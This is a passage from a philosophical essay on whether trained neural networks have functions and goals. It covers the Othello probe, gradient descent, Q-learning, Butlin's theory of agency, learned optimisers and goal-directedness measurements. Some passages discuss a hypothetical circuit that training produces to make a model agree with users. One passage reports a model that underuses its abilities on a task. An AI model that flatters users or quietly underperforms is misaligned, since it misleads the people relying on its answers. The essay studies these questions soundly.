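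The rat's behaviour is also circular. Pressing produces the current and the current leads to more pressing, so it may seem just as reasonable to say that the current is for producing more pressing. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru discusses a similar loop, in which compulsive self-harm releases endorphins, the body's natural painkillers, which reward the person and lead to more self-harm. Capraru thinks that the self-harm has the function of releasing endorphins, but that the endorphins don't have the function of causing self-harm. The person self-harms for the sake of the endorphins, and seeks the endorphins for the relief they bring.

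In Capraru's theory, functions contribute to a "homestate", a state that a system tends to reach from different starting points because it adjusts to obstacles. This suggests a further test for the rat. The experimenters could connect the current to a pedal instead of the lever. If the rat then learned to step on the pedal and ignored the lever, it would be pursuing the current by whatever means worked, rather than using the current as a means of pressing levers.

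### Habits that sustain one another

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals on how an animal's habits are organised now. In the tradition they draw on, the heart is supposed to pump because the rest of the body depends on its pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body. They think an animal's habits can depend on one another in a similar way.

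A habit tends to maintain itself, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make it easier for the animal to repeat. But Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a creature with goals. In their view, goals require a web of habits that support or interfere with one another. What an animal does can then be good or bad for the web, as a change in temperature can be good or bad for a living cell.

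On their view, behaviour has a goal only if the animal starts it in relation to that goal, adjusts or changes its methods when something disturbs it, and ends it in a way that makes sense given the goal. The animal may stop because it recognises that it has succeeded, or give up in a way that fits the rest of what it is doing. If it hasn't succeeded, it may persist. An error is a failure of coordination among the animal's goals and habits. Their main example is an infant who has found a toy in one place several times, watches someone hide it in another, and still reaches towards the first. They argue that the infant is pursuing a goal, and that the mistake comes from a conflict between goals and habits that usually work together.

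The rat meets some of these requirements. It heads for the lever and could adapt if someone put a barrier in the way. But after getting the current, it keeps pressing instead of moving on to something else, and this disrupts the habits of feeding and resting that keep it alive. Barandiaran and Rama can therefore say that something is wrong with the rat as a whole, even if its learning is working normally and every press delivers the current. They could say the same of an exact double of the rat that had just come into existence, because their account doesn't rely on its history.

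Their account works less well if the habit takes over completely. Suppose the rat's other habits gradually changed until they all served pressing the lever. The rat would sleep beside the lever, guard it from other rats, and eat just enough to continue. Its habits would support one another, and pressing would be good for the web they formed. Barandiaran and Rama could object that the web also has to support the rat's body, since they think of behaviour as contributing to the life of the organism, but this rat eats enough to survive. By their own standard, pressing the lever would seem to be one of its goals.

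## Can training give the parts of a neural network functions?

The rat at the lever learned with a brain that evolution had already shaped. A neural network starts from random weights and has no ancestors, so if its parts have functions, they must get them from training or from people. In the robot that drives to a green lamp instead of its charger, a group of connected weights turns the wheels towards green light. Researchers call a group like this, which does an identifiable job, a circuit. Engineers could find this circuit by testing the robot and still not know whether steering towards green light is the circuit's function or just something it does.

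*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. From these alone, the probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

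The probe might have been computing the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also altered the activations, for example to turn a black square white. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The model was therefore using these activations to choose its moves, although the engineers had not asked for a record of the board and had specified only the data, the layout of the network and a loss for predicting the next move.

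### Weights that lower the loss

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to the parts of a network much as natural selection gives them to organs. Hearts persisted because they pumped blood. Training, they say, tends to retain arrangements of weights that reduce the loss, so an arrangement's function is what it does to reduce the loss. For example, keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves in a board game, which lowers the loss, and this would explain why the trained model does it. Butlin takes a similar view, as do Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

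Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are right that randomness doesn't matter. If useful mutations were more common than harmful ones, hearts would still be for pumping, as long as hearts had spread because they pumped.

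But their reason would also apply to a ball rolling into a valley. The ball moves toward lower height, and teachers often use it to explain gradient descent, but no part of the ball has the function of reaching the bottom. It rolls because of the ground under it, not because of anything it did earlier. In training, by contrast, a program runs the network, measures how far its output is from what people asked for, and changes each weight according to its effect on that output.

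### One step of gradient descent

The comparison with selection is easier to check in the network with a single weight. With an input of 2 and a desired output of 6, one step of gradient descent moved the weight from 1 to 1.8, which reduced the loss from 16 to 5.76.

An evolutionary procedure could also produce a weight of 1.8. It might copy the network twice, randomly change the weight to 0.2 in one copy and 1.8 in the other, and test all three versions. The losses would be 31.36 for a weight of 0.2, 16 for a weight of 1 and 5.76 for a weight of 1.8. The procedure would keep the version with the lowest loss and delete the others, so the weight would be 1.8 because that value had performed better than the other two.

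In gradient descent, the program ran the network with the weight at 1, calculated that the loss would fall if the weight rose, and changed the weight to 1.8. It had not tried 1.8 beforehand, and it never tried a rival value such as 0.2. The effect of the old value explains the new one, much as feeling that a shower is too cold explains why someone turns the tap. "Correction" describes this process better than "selection".

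Later, feedback does start to preserve the weight because of its effects, which is what stabilisation means. The weight moves to 2.28, then to about 2.57, and keeps approaching 3. At 3 the output is 6, the error is zero and the program leaves the weight alone. If something knocked it up to 3.5, the next two steps would bring it back to 3.3 and then 3.18. So training does retain weights because they reduce the error, but only once they have reached good values. Real training moves weights towards good values and stabilises them at the same time, because it uses different examples at each step and keeps making small corrections to weights that are already mostly right.

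A weight can also last through training without doing anything useful. Suppose the network has a second weight, which multiplies an input that is always 0 during training. Changing this weight makes no difference to the output, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Engineers could distinguish it from the useful weight by changing both and resuming training, which would correct the useful weight but leave the idle one at its new value. If the second input is ever nonzero when people use the network, the idle weight will affect the output. An account that bases functions on training should treat that effect as an accident.

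### Rivals inside the network

The difference between selection, stabilisation and correction matters because theories of function have different requirements. Cummins doesn't require any particular history. On his theory, the activations in the Othello model have the function of tracking the board once someone has correctly explained the model's play in those terms. Shea requires feedback to have stabilised a robust outcome, but he doesn't require rivals or copies, so his theory is the easiest to extend to training. The model's success in predicting legal moves could be a task function, and a circuit would matter because of how it contributes to that success.

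Garson does require competition, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests where it might be found. A large network begins with a huge variety of random weights, which can serve as the equivalent of variation in a population. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others. On this picture, the competition is between different patterns within one network, not between different values of the same weight.

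A simplified version of the robot shows how such patterns can compete. Suppose its steering command is the sum of two products:

command = (*a* × lamp signal) + (*b* × charger signal)

The lamp gives a signal of 2 because it is bright, and the dull grey charger gives a signal of 1. The lamp and charger always appear together in training, and the correct command is 6. If both weights start at 0 and the step size is again 0.05, the first step raises *a* to 1.2 and *b* to 0.6, giving a command of 3. The second step raises them to 1.8 and 0.9, giving 4.5. The weights settle at 2.4 and 1.2, where the command is 6.

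Without the lamp, *b* would have risen to 6. It stopped at 1.2 because the lamp's weight had removed most of the error, leaving little for the charger's weight to correct. The command is now 4.8 if the robot sees only the lamp and 1.2 if it sees only the charger. The robot has learned to respond four times as strongly to the lamp as to the charger, although it was rewarded for reaching the charger.

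This resembles the competition between synapses for a muscle fibre. The two weights are of the same type, and each grows only while some error remains, so the error might count as the common resource that Garson requires. But "resource" is an odd word for a measure of failure, and a losing synapse disappears, whereas the charger's weight only ended up smaller than it would otherwise have been. Garson's theory covers this case only if we read his definition generously.

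Millikan requires copying, but gradient descent repeatedly changes one network without copying anything. However, developers often train several versions of a model, test them and release the best one, then copy its weights onto many machines. This is selection followed by copying, but the selection is very coarse. If a company chooses one model out of five, many of the circuits in the winner may not have contributed to its success. Natural selection could favour hearts for pumping because it acted on enormous numbers of animals over a very long time.

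Derived purposes offer another way to extend her account. Suppose the training program has the general purpose of finding weights that lower the loss. The weights it finds then have a derived purpose of lowering the loss, much as the rat's new habit has a purpose that follows from an inherited rule. Even a weight that has just moved to 1.8 for the first time would have this purpose. But the training program has no evolutionary history, and its purpose presumably comes from the engineers who wrote it. The functions of the weights would then ultimately come from people.

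### Cats or the word "cat"

If training does give a circuit a function, we still have to work out which one. In its first stage of training, a language model lowers its loss only by predicting text better. A circuit that becomes active when a passage is about cats might have the function of tracking cats, or of tracking the word "cat" and the words that tend to occur with it. Both descriptions fit the same successes in training, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" fitted the same snaps of the frog's tongue.

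Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict words. A model that had some grasp of physics would be better at predicting the next word in a physics textbook. They also point out that a causal chain runs from cats to text about cats to the model, even though the model has never encountered a cat.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues against Coelho Mollo and Millière that theories like Millikan's earned their credibility with animals that have no language and were selected for things like feeding and fleeing. He argues that the theories lose their explanatory power when we apply them to systems selected for producing adequate language.

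This objection is strong when a model has learned only to predict text. If a frog's ancestors had snapped at specks of card instead of food, the frog would not exist, however reliable their eyes were, because card doesn't feed frogs. But if a model were trained on a detailed encyclopedia of a country, its weights would be the same whether the country was real or imaginary, as long as the text and the rest of the training were the same. The country's existence affects the model only by affecting the text.

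The objection is weaker when the reward depends on something besides text. The robot earned its points by docking. When a model is rewarded for code that passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what happens when a machine runs the code. If human raters check whether an answer is true, the reward may also depend on the facts, but raters who don't check will reward whatever sounds true.

The Othello model doesn't settle the matter, because its board might be only a useful summary of the moves so far. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses models trained only on text in a 2026 paper in *Mind and Language*. According to the summary on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he thinks they may well represent the world beyond the text, but that researchers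 would have to rule out more modest interpretations of their inner states to establish this.

### Roman concrete

Neural networks are also artefacts, which people make and use for their purposes. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that some philosophers apply causal-role and historical accounts of function to artefacts too. But for a whole AI system, people's intentions seem the obvious source of its function. If a bank buys a program to predict credit risk, predicting credit risk is the program's function, however it works inside.

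It is harder to see how intentions could give functions to the parts. The designer of a watch knows what each gear does and includes it for that purpose. Hurshman argues in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that engineers' intentions don't give functions to the parts of opaque neural networks, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. The engineers who trained the robot wanted it to reach the charger, but they had no plans for the weight on the lamp signal and may not have known it existed.

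In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Williams (2026) replies that people's intentions can indirectly give the parts functions. Metasemantics asks what gives representations their content, and etiological functions are those that come from a thing's history. Williams instead starts with the deployment functions of a whole system, which depend on what people design, deploy or use it to do. A part has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

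A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it to predict the next word. If a circuit in the chatbot helps it answer them by keeping track of dates, that circuit has the function of keeping track of dates, even if nobody knows the circuit exists.

Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but Williams thinks the minerals still had the function of forming them, because this is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. The comparison with neural networks is apt because the minerals grew through reactions between water and rock. Nobody put them in place, just as nobody sets a network's weights by hand.

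Hurshman's defenders could answer that the minerals had a useful effect but no function, and that only the concrete as a whole had a function. This is consistent, but it has an awkward result. If someone discovered what the minerals did and began making concrete with that in mind, the minerals in the new concrete would have a function that identical minerals in a Roman harbour lacked. On this view, a circuit might similarly acquire a function when a researcher worked out what it did and decided to rely on it. Most people would say that the researcher had discovered a function the circuit already had, and Williams can agree with them.

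### When a part fails

Williams claims that his account meets three requirements for a theory of functions for AI systems. It sets a standard that parts can fail to meet. It allows for misrepresentation, because a circuit that is supposed to carry information about something may fail to carry it. And it suits the aims of researchers who study the insides of networks to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and make models more useful. Williams says that an account based on training also meets the first two requirements but not the third, because these researchers are mostly interested in how a model performs the tasks people use it for now.

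The first claim needs more support. On Williams's definition, a part has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F. If someone damages the circuit that tracks dates so badly that it no longer tracks them, it contributes nothing, so it seems to have lost its function. Cummins's definition had the same problem with a heart that can no longer pump. Williams says that a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but then something has to determine which contribution is characteristic.

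A damaged circuit's function could be what the same circuit does in undamaged copies of the model, or what it did before the damage. Either would give the right answer here. But the first relies on a comparison with similar things, as Conley's account does, and the second relies on history. Williams can accept a little history, as long as it is the history of the model's use and not of its training, but he would then have to give up the idea that a part's function depends only on what it contributes now.

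His third claim is right about much of this research. Researchers can predict that the robot will miss its charger when someone moves the lamp if they know that it steers mostly by the lamp, and they can discover that without studying how it learned to do so. But they also want to know why a circuit is there at all and what kinds of training would produce another like it, and they can answer those questions only by studying the history of training.

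People may also want different things from the same system. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing lies, although its developer trained it to refuse. Because Williams's definition includes use as well as design, writing lies is one of the chatbot's deployment functions. A circuit that makes the chatbot's prose persuasive then has the function of helping to deceive people, while a circuit that recognises requests for lies has the function of preventing that deception. Neither conclusion is absurd, but whether the system has worked properly depends on whether we judge it by the fraudster's purposes or the developer's.

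### The coin detector in Panama

In 1987, Dennett imagined a drinks machine, built in the United States, with a device that detects quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a particular state and the machine accepts the coin. If a worthless metal disc of the same size and weight puts it into that state, the device has made a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where people use it to accept quarter-balboas, coins that the device can't distinguish from American quarters. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the device's function is now to detect quarter-balboas, and it makes a mistake when an American quarter triggers it.

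If use can change the function of a coin detector, it can presumably do the same for a circuit. Suppose the robot's makers sell it to an office that puts green lamps beside people's desks and uses the robot to deliver post. The weight on the lamp signal caused errors when the robot was supposed to find its charger, but now it has the function of guiding the robot to the right desk. Someone who considers only the robot's training would have to say that its circuits still have their old functions and now happen to be useful for something else.

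Dennett did not think there had to be an exact moment when the device stopped detecting quarters and started detecting quarter-balboas. He also pointed out that a buyer in Panama might have picked this machine because it could detect the local coins. It would then be in Panama because of that ability, and selection would have given it its new function. The office might likewise have tested several robots and bought the one that was best at reaching green lamps. In that case, we would reach the same verdict whether we appealed to intention or to selection, since people often select things because of what they intend to do with them.

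### A circuit that nobody wants

Goldstein and Levinstein write that developers train language models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". Suppose human raters give higher marks to answers they already agree with, and training produces a circuit that detects a user's opinion and shifts the model's answer towards it. The company deploys the model to answer questions accurately, and its users want accurate answers.

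If training confers functions in the way that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, this circuit has the function of making answers agree with users, since it exists because agreement raised the reward. It is then working as it should even when it makes the model endorse a user's mistake. Shea's theory gives a similar result if feedback has made agreement a robust outcome of the whole model. Garson's does too, provided that the circuit grew by displacing others that would have made the answers more accurate. These results don't establish that the model as a whole has the goal of pleasing people.

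Millikan's theory leaves the case open, as it did with the smoker. If the purpose of the training program is to produce whatever gets high marks, the circuit has a derived purpose of making answers agree with users. If its purpose is to produce good answers, and the marks are only evidence of how good they are, the circuit is the result of training that went wrong. The engineers wrote a program that maximises marks because they wanted good answers, so both descriptions of its purpose are reasonable. Cummins would say that the circuit has a function relative to an explanation of how the model pleases its raters, but not that it is supposed to please them. On Hurshman's argument, the circuit has no function derived from intentions, but neither does any other circuit the engineers don't know about.

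For Williams, whether the circuit has a deployment function depends on what it contributes to accurate answers. It may contribute something, because users are often right and a model that is unsure of a fact might do better by agreeing with them. Engineers could find out by disabling the circuit and measuring the change in accuracy. If answers become more accurate, the circuit was making them worse and had no deployment function. If they become less accurate, then making answers agree with users is one of the circuit's functions, even though nobody wanted a model that did this.

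## When does a trained system have a goal, and not only working parts?

If training rewards a chatbot for agreeing with its users, one of its circuits may have the function of making it agree with them. That doesn't mean the chatbot has the goal of pleasing people. A heart can perform its function well or badly, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Butlin argues that goals, like functions, come from a history of learning or selection, but that only a particular kind of history produces goals. Only some ways of training a network provide that kind of history.

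### An image classifier and a game player

AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues described in 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its engineers trained it by supervised learning on labelled pictures. Pictures of pandas came to produce a certain pattern of activations, which produced the answer "panda".

AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions for action when it labels a panda, just as the bird does when it pecks at a red pellet. The pattern is correlated with pictures of pandas, and AlexNet learned to output "panda" when the pattern occurs, partly because of that correlation. Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, because AlexNet has the function of classifying images but doesn't pursue any goal.

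Butlin distinguishes AlexNet from the systems that researchers usually call agents, which he considers to be the systems that have goals. This is his answer to anyone who says that AlexNet's goal is to label pictures correctly. His example of an agent is DQN, described by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues in 2015, which learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN received the screen's pixels and chose among the actions available to a human player, and its reward was the game score. Its engineers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one when they trained it on another.

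AlexNet's training program had the correct answer for each picture, but DQN's had only the change in the score, which might be zero even after an excellent move. DQN's moves also changed what appeared on the screen, while AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. To play well, DQN had to learn to reach situations in which it could score.

### How a move gets credit for a later reward

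Suppose a game starts in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key scores no points but leads to a second room, where opening a chest scores 10 points and ends the game.

DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it has an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow. After every action, the training procedure calculates the temporal-difference error:

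*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give a new estimate of the action's value, and the error is the difference between this and the old estimate. The procedure then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. This example uses a learning rate of 0.5, which moves the estimate halfway, and a γ of 0.9, with every estimate starting at 0.

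In the first game, the system takes the key. This scores nothing, and the estimate for opening the chest is still 0, so the error is 0 and no estimate changes. The system then opens the chest and scores 10. Nothing comes after that, so the error is 10 and the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5.

In the second game, the system takes the key again. It still gets no immediate reward, but the best action in the room the key leads to now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for taking the key rises to 2.25. If the system tries the coin in another game, the error is 1 and the estimate for taking the coin rises to 0.5. Taking the key now has the higher estimate, although only the coin has given an immediate reward.

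After many games, the estimates approach 10 for the chest, 9 for the key and 1 for the coin. This works only if the system sometimes tries actions with low estimates, because otherwise a system that took the coin first might never try the key. Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that neuroscientists think some nerve cells in animals signal a similar error by releasing dopamine.

The trained system takes the key because of what that leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. AlexNet could not have learned it, because its training compared each answer with a label and did not depend on what happened next.

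### What a goal requires

Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- At least some of the time, it responds to different inputs with different outputs because of a process that involves learning.
- That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

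On this view, training gives functions to the weights of both AlexNet and DQN. But DQN also has goals, because we can explain its moves by how they contribute to its score over a whole game. Those goals belong to the system as a whole, because the whole system plays the game.

The conditions don't require a particular method of learning. A program called R-Max learns tables that predict what each action will lead to, then calculates which sequence of actions will bring the most reward over a fixed number of steps. Monte Carlo control makes no such predictions, but plays many games and averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin counts systems of both kinds as agents. He excludes a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation it faces next. He also excludes a program that calculates the best route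 through a maze from a map its programmer supplied, because it hasn't learned anything.

On this account, the robot that earned points for docking has a goal, because steering round a box helped it earn points only by bringing it closer to its charger. But the simplified robot whose weights settled at 2.4 and 1.2 learned from correct steering commands, as AlexNet learned from correct labels, so it would have no goal even if it drove the same way. We still can't tell from this account whether the first robot's goal is the charger or the lamp.

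Butlin leaves testing his proposal on living things to future work, and the hoverfly shows why such tests matter. A male turns away from an approaching female because doing so lets him meet her a moment later. This looks instrumental, but the behaviour comes from evolution, not learning. Although Butlin says that selection can also give rise to goals, his definition of an agent mentions only learning. Taken literally, the definition implies that DQN has the goal of scoring points but that the hoverfly's chase, if entirely innate, isn't an action at all. Butlin could avoid this implication, which is hard to accept, by allowing the right kind of natural selection to take the place of learning.

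### Frozen systems and copies

Butlin defines agents by their actions, which are outputs that the right kind of learning explains. A DQN is therefore still an agent after engineers fix its weights, as they often do once a system performs well enough. A new network becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. If agents were instead things that could learn to behave instrumentally, a system would stop being an agent when its training ended, and an untrained network that acted at random would already be one. Butlin's view seems right, since a person who could no longer learn anything could still go to the kitchen for a glass of water.

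Suppose engineers record what a trained DQN does on millions of screens, and use the recordings as correct answers to train a second network by supervised learning. The second network plays exactly as DQN does, taking the key and then opening the chest, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training only compared its moves with DQN's, and would have taught it to copy useless moves just as well. The chest's 10 points explain why DQN takes the key, but they explain the copy's behaviour only through their effect on the recordings. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning.

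This is consistent, but engineers could copy DQN's weights onto another computer. Copying a file is no more sensitive to instrumental value than supervised learning is, yet the copy seems to be as much of an agent as a frozen DQN. Butlin could answer that the copy has the mechanism that reinforcement learning produced, whereas the imitator has a new one. But the imitator might develop a very similar mechanism, and it isn't obvious how similar that mechanism would have to be for the imitator to have a goal.

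Developers often train a small language model on the answers of a larger one, a process called distillation. If the larger model learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning, Butlin's account may imply that it has goals and the smaller one doesn't, even if they would behave the same way. This makes little difference when predicting what the smaller model will do, but matters more when judging whether it is making a mistake by its own standards or only by its developers'.

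### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During this training, the model's guess doesn't affect its next input, because the text is already fixed. When people use the model to write, its words do become part of its input, so choosing them with later words in mind would help. But the model has had no chance to learn to do this from the results of its choices.

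Looking ahead isn't enough either. Some translation programs compare several possible sentences before choosing one. Butlin says that this isn't agency, because the program's output is the whole sentence, and the program doesn't choose that sentence for its effect on later inputs.

He also noted that developers were already fine-tuning some language models by reinforcement learning, which has since become more common. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* reports that during 2024 AI companies devoted a growing share of their training budgets to the stages after text prediction, many of which use reinforcement learning.

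Suppose developers train a model to repair software. It opens a file, runs some tests, reads the error messages and edits the code, and it earns a reward only if all the tests pass at the end. Opening the file earns nothing, but the model becomes more likely to do it because it leads to a repair. This is like taking the key to reach the chest. A model trained this way seems to be an agent by Butlin's definition, at least when it does what this training taught it to do.

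The definition is harder to apply when developers reward single answers to single questions. If each word is an output, early words affect later inputs and the reward comes at the end, so the training is sensitive to instrumental value. If the whole answer is one output, it affects no later inputs, and the model is more like the program that chooses among slot machines. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which favours counting the whole answer as one output, but reinforcement learning usually adjusts the probability of each word separately.

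A model trained on long tasks still gets much of its behaviour from learning to predict text. Since Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, he could say that such a model is acting when it runs tests but not when it makes small talk. It may then be more useful to ask which of the model's outputs reinforcement learning explains than whether the model has goals.

Butlin has since argued, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something more demanding, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons". In a later paper, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, he discusses language agents, which combine a language model with other components that help it interact with an environment. He says it isn't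 obvious that these are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. This fits his earlier account, since connecting a text predictor to a web browser doesn't give it a history of learning from the effects of its outputs.

### Goals as good predictions

Daniel Dennett thought that people attribute goals by taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) roughly summarises this view as saying that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well it fits that description.

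The essay *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the following example. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say that it had goals if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The intentional stance does not distinguish DQN from its supervised copy, because "it is trying to score points" predicts both equally well. It also explains why attributing a goal to AlexNet seems odd. We can predict no more by saying that AlexNet is trying to label pandas than by saying that it labels them.

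Whether it is useful to say that a language model has goals depends on how stable its behaviour is. A model that bargained hard when asked politely but gave in when asked rudely would not fit the description "wants a low price". Goldstein and Levinstein find that the behaviour of language models in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but they don't think the evidence is decisive.

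Dennett's approach is useful for prediction, but a goal is also a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. If we choose the goal that best predicts what a system does, regular mistakes tend to become part of the goal. For example, a male hoverfly's goal would include chasing pebbles, which Millikan's account denies. Dennett can allow for occasional mistakes, because a simple goal with a few exceptions may be more useful than a complicated goal with none. He has more difficulty allowing for a mistake that a system always makes.

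### Objectives inside the system

Evan Hubinger and colleagues offered a different test in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

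R-Max meets both Hubinger's test and Butlin's, because it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. A program that plans a route on a map its programmer supplied meets only Hubinger's. DQN meets Butlin's test but not Hubinger's, because it picks whichever of a few actions has the highest estimated value, which is barely a search, and doesn't consider what each action will lead to.

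Butlin argues that tests based on what happens just before an output have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that point. But someone who prefers Hubinger's test could accept this and say DQN has only well-trained habits. Psychologists make a similar distinction between animals that act from habit and animals that act for the sake of an outcome. Butlin says his account of goals isn't meant to capture that distinction.

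In the game with the key, suppose DQN's estimates have reached 10 for opening the chest, 9 for taking the key and 1 for taking the coin, and someone then empties the chest. If DQN keeps learning at the same rate and always chooses the action with the higher estimate, it will take the key and open the empty chest six more times before its estimate for the key drops below 1 and it takes the coin instead. If it has stopped learning, it will keep taking the key. A program that looked ahead using a table of rewards could switch to the coin as soon as the table showed that the chest was empty. Many people would say that only this program was taking the key in order to get what was in the chest. DQN does take the key because doing so led to points, but that explanation is about its past.

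*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also bases agency on what a system can do now. It proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that standard, an exact double of an agent would presumably be an agent as soon as it existed.

An objective is much harder to find in a language model than in R-Max, where programmers wrote the part that calculates rewards. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested indirectly whether language models value some situations for what they lead to, using 20 imaginary scenarios, each with two starting states and two outcomes. For example, one starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome and the other a 20% chance. The test measured how well a model's preferences among all four fitted a single set of values for the two outcomes. The fit was better in more capable models.

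The result is some evidence that the models' stated preferences are coherent. But a model could learn from text alone that people prefer a 70% chance of something good to a 20% chance, so the result doesn't show that a model chooses its own outputs because of what they will lead to.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to quantify the idea behind the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, the better we can predict behaviour by assuming it is the best way to achieve a goal, the more it is directed at that goal. A mouse that wanders randomly through a maze gets the lowest score for the goal of reaching some cheese, and a mouse that always takes the single best route gets the highest.

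Rajcic and Søgaard describe cases where this gives strange results. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse wherever it goes, every route is again equally good. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero when a system can't affect whether the goal is achieved, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting it depends on how we set up the model.

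Their more serious objection is that we have to specify the goal before we can measure anything. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This goes slightly too far, because once we have specified a goal and a set of tests, how well the mouse's behaviour fits that goal is an objective fact. But we can't tell from the score whether we specified the right goal, which is the same problem we had with the frog and the speck of card.

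A low score may also mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an imprecise tool to measure them. They worked out how tall a tower each model was able to build by testing skills such as measuring separately. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres and a model was able to build one of 18, building one of 17 would score 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, because the model gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained.

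Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this task and three related ones in the spring of 2025, and most did not use their abilities fully. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a low score could result from a conflicting goal.

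### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a language model's behaviour and also looked for signs of a goal inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They used 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each.

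In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Its accuracy was 100% when there were no obstacles and 66.6% in the most complicated mazes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just habitually moving in a certain direction. The hypothesis that it was trying to reach the goal square predicted its behaviour well.

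The researchers then added a key to some of the mazes. When the model needed the key to open a door, it picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In other mazes, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

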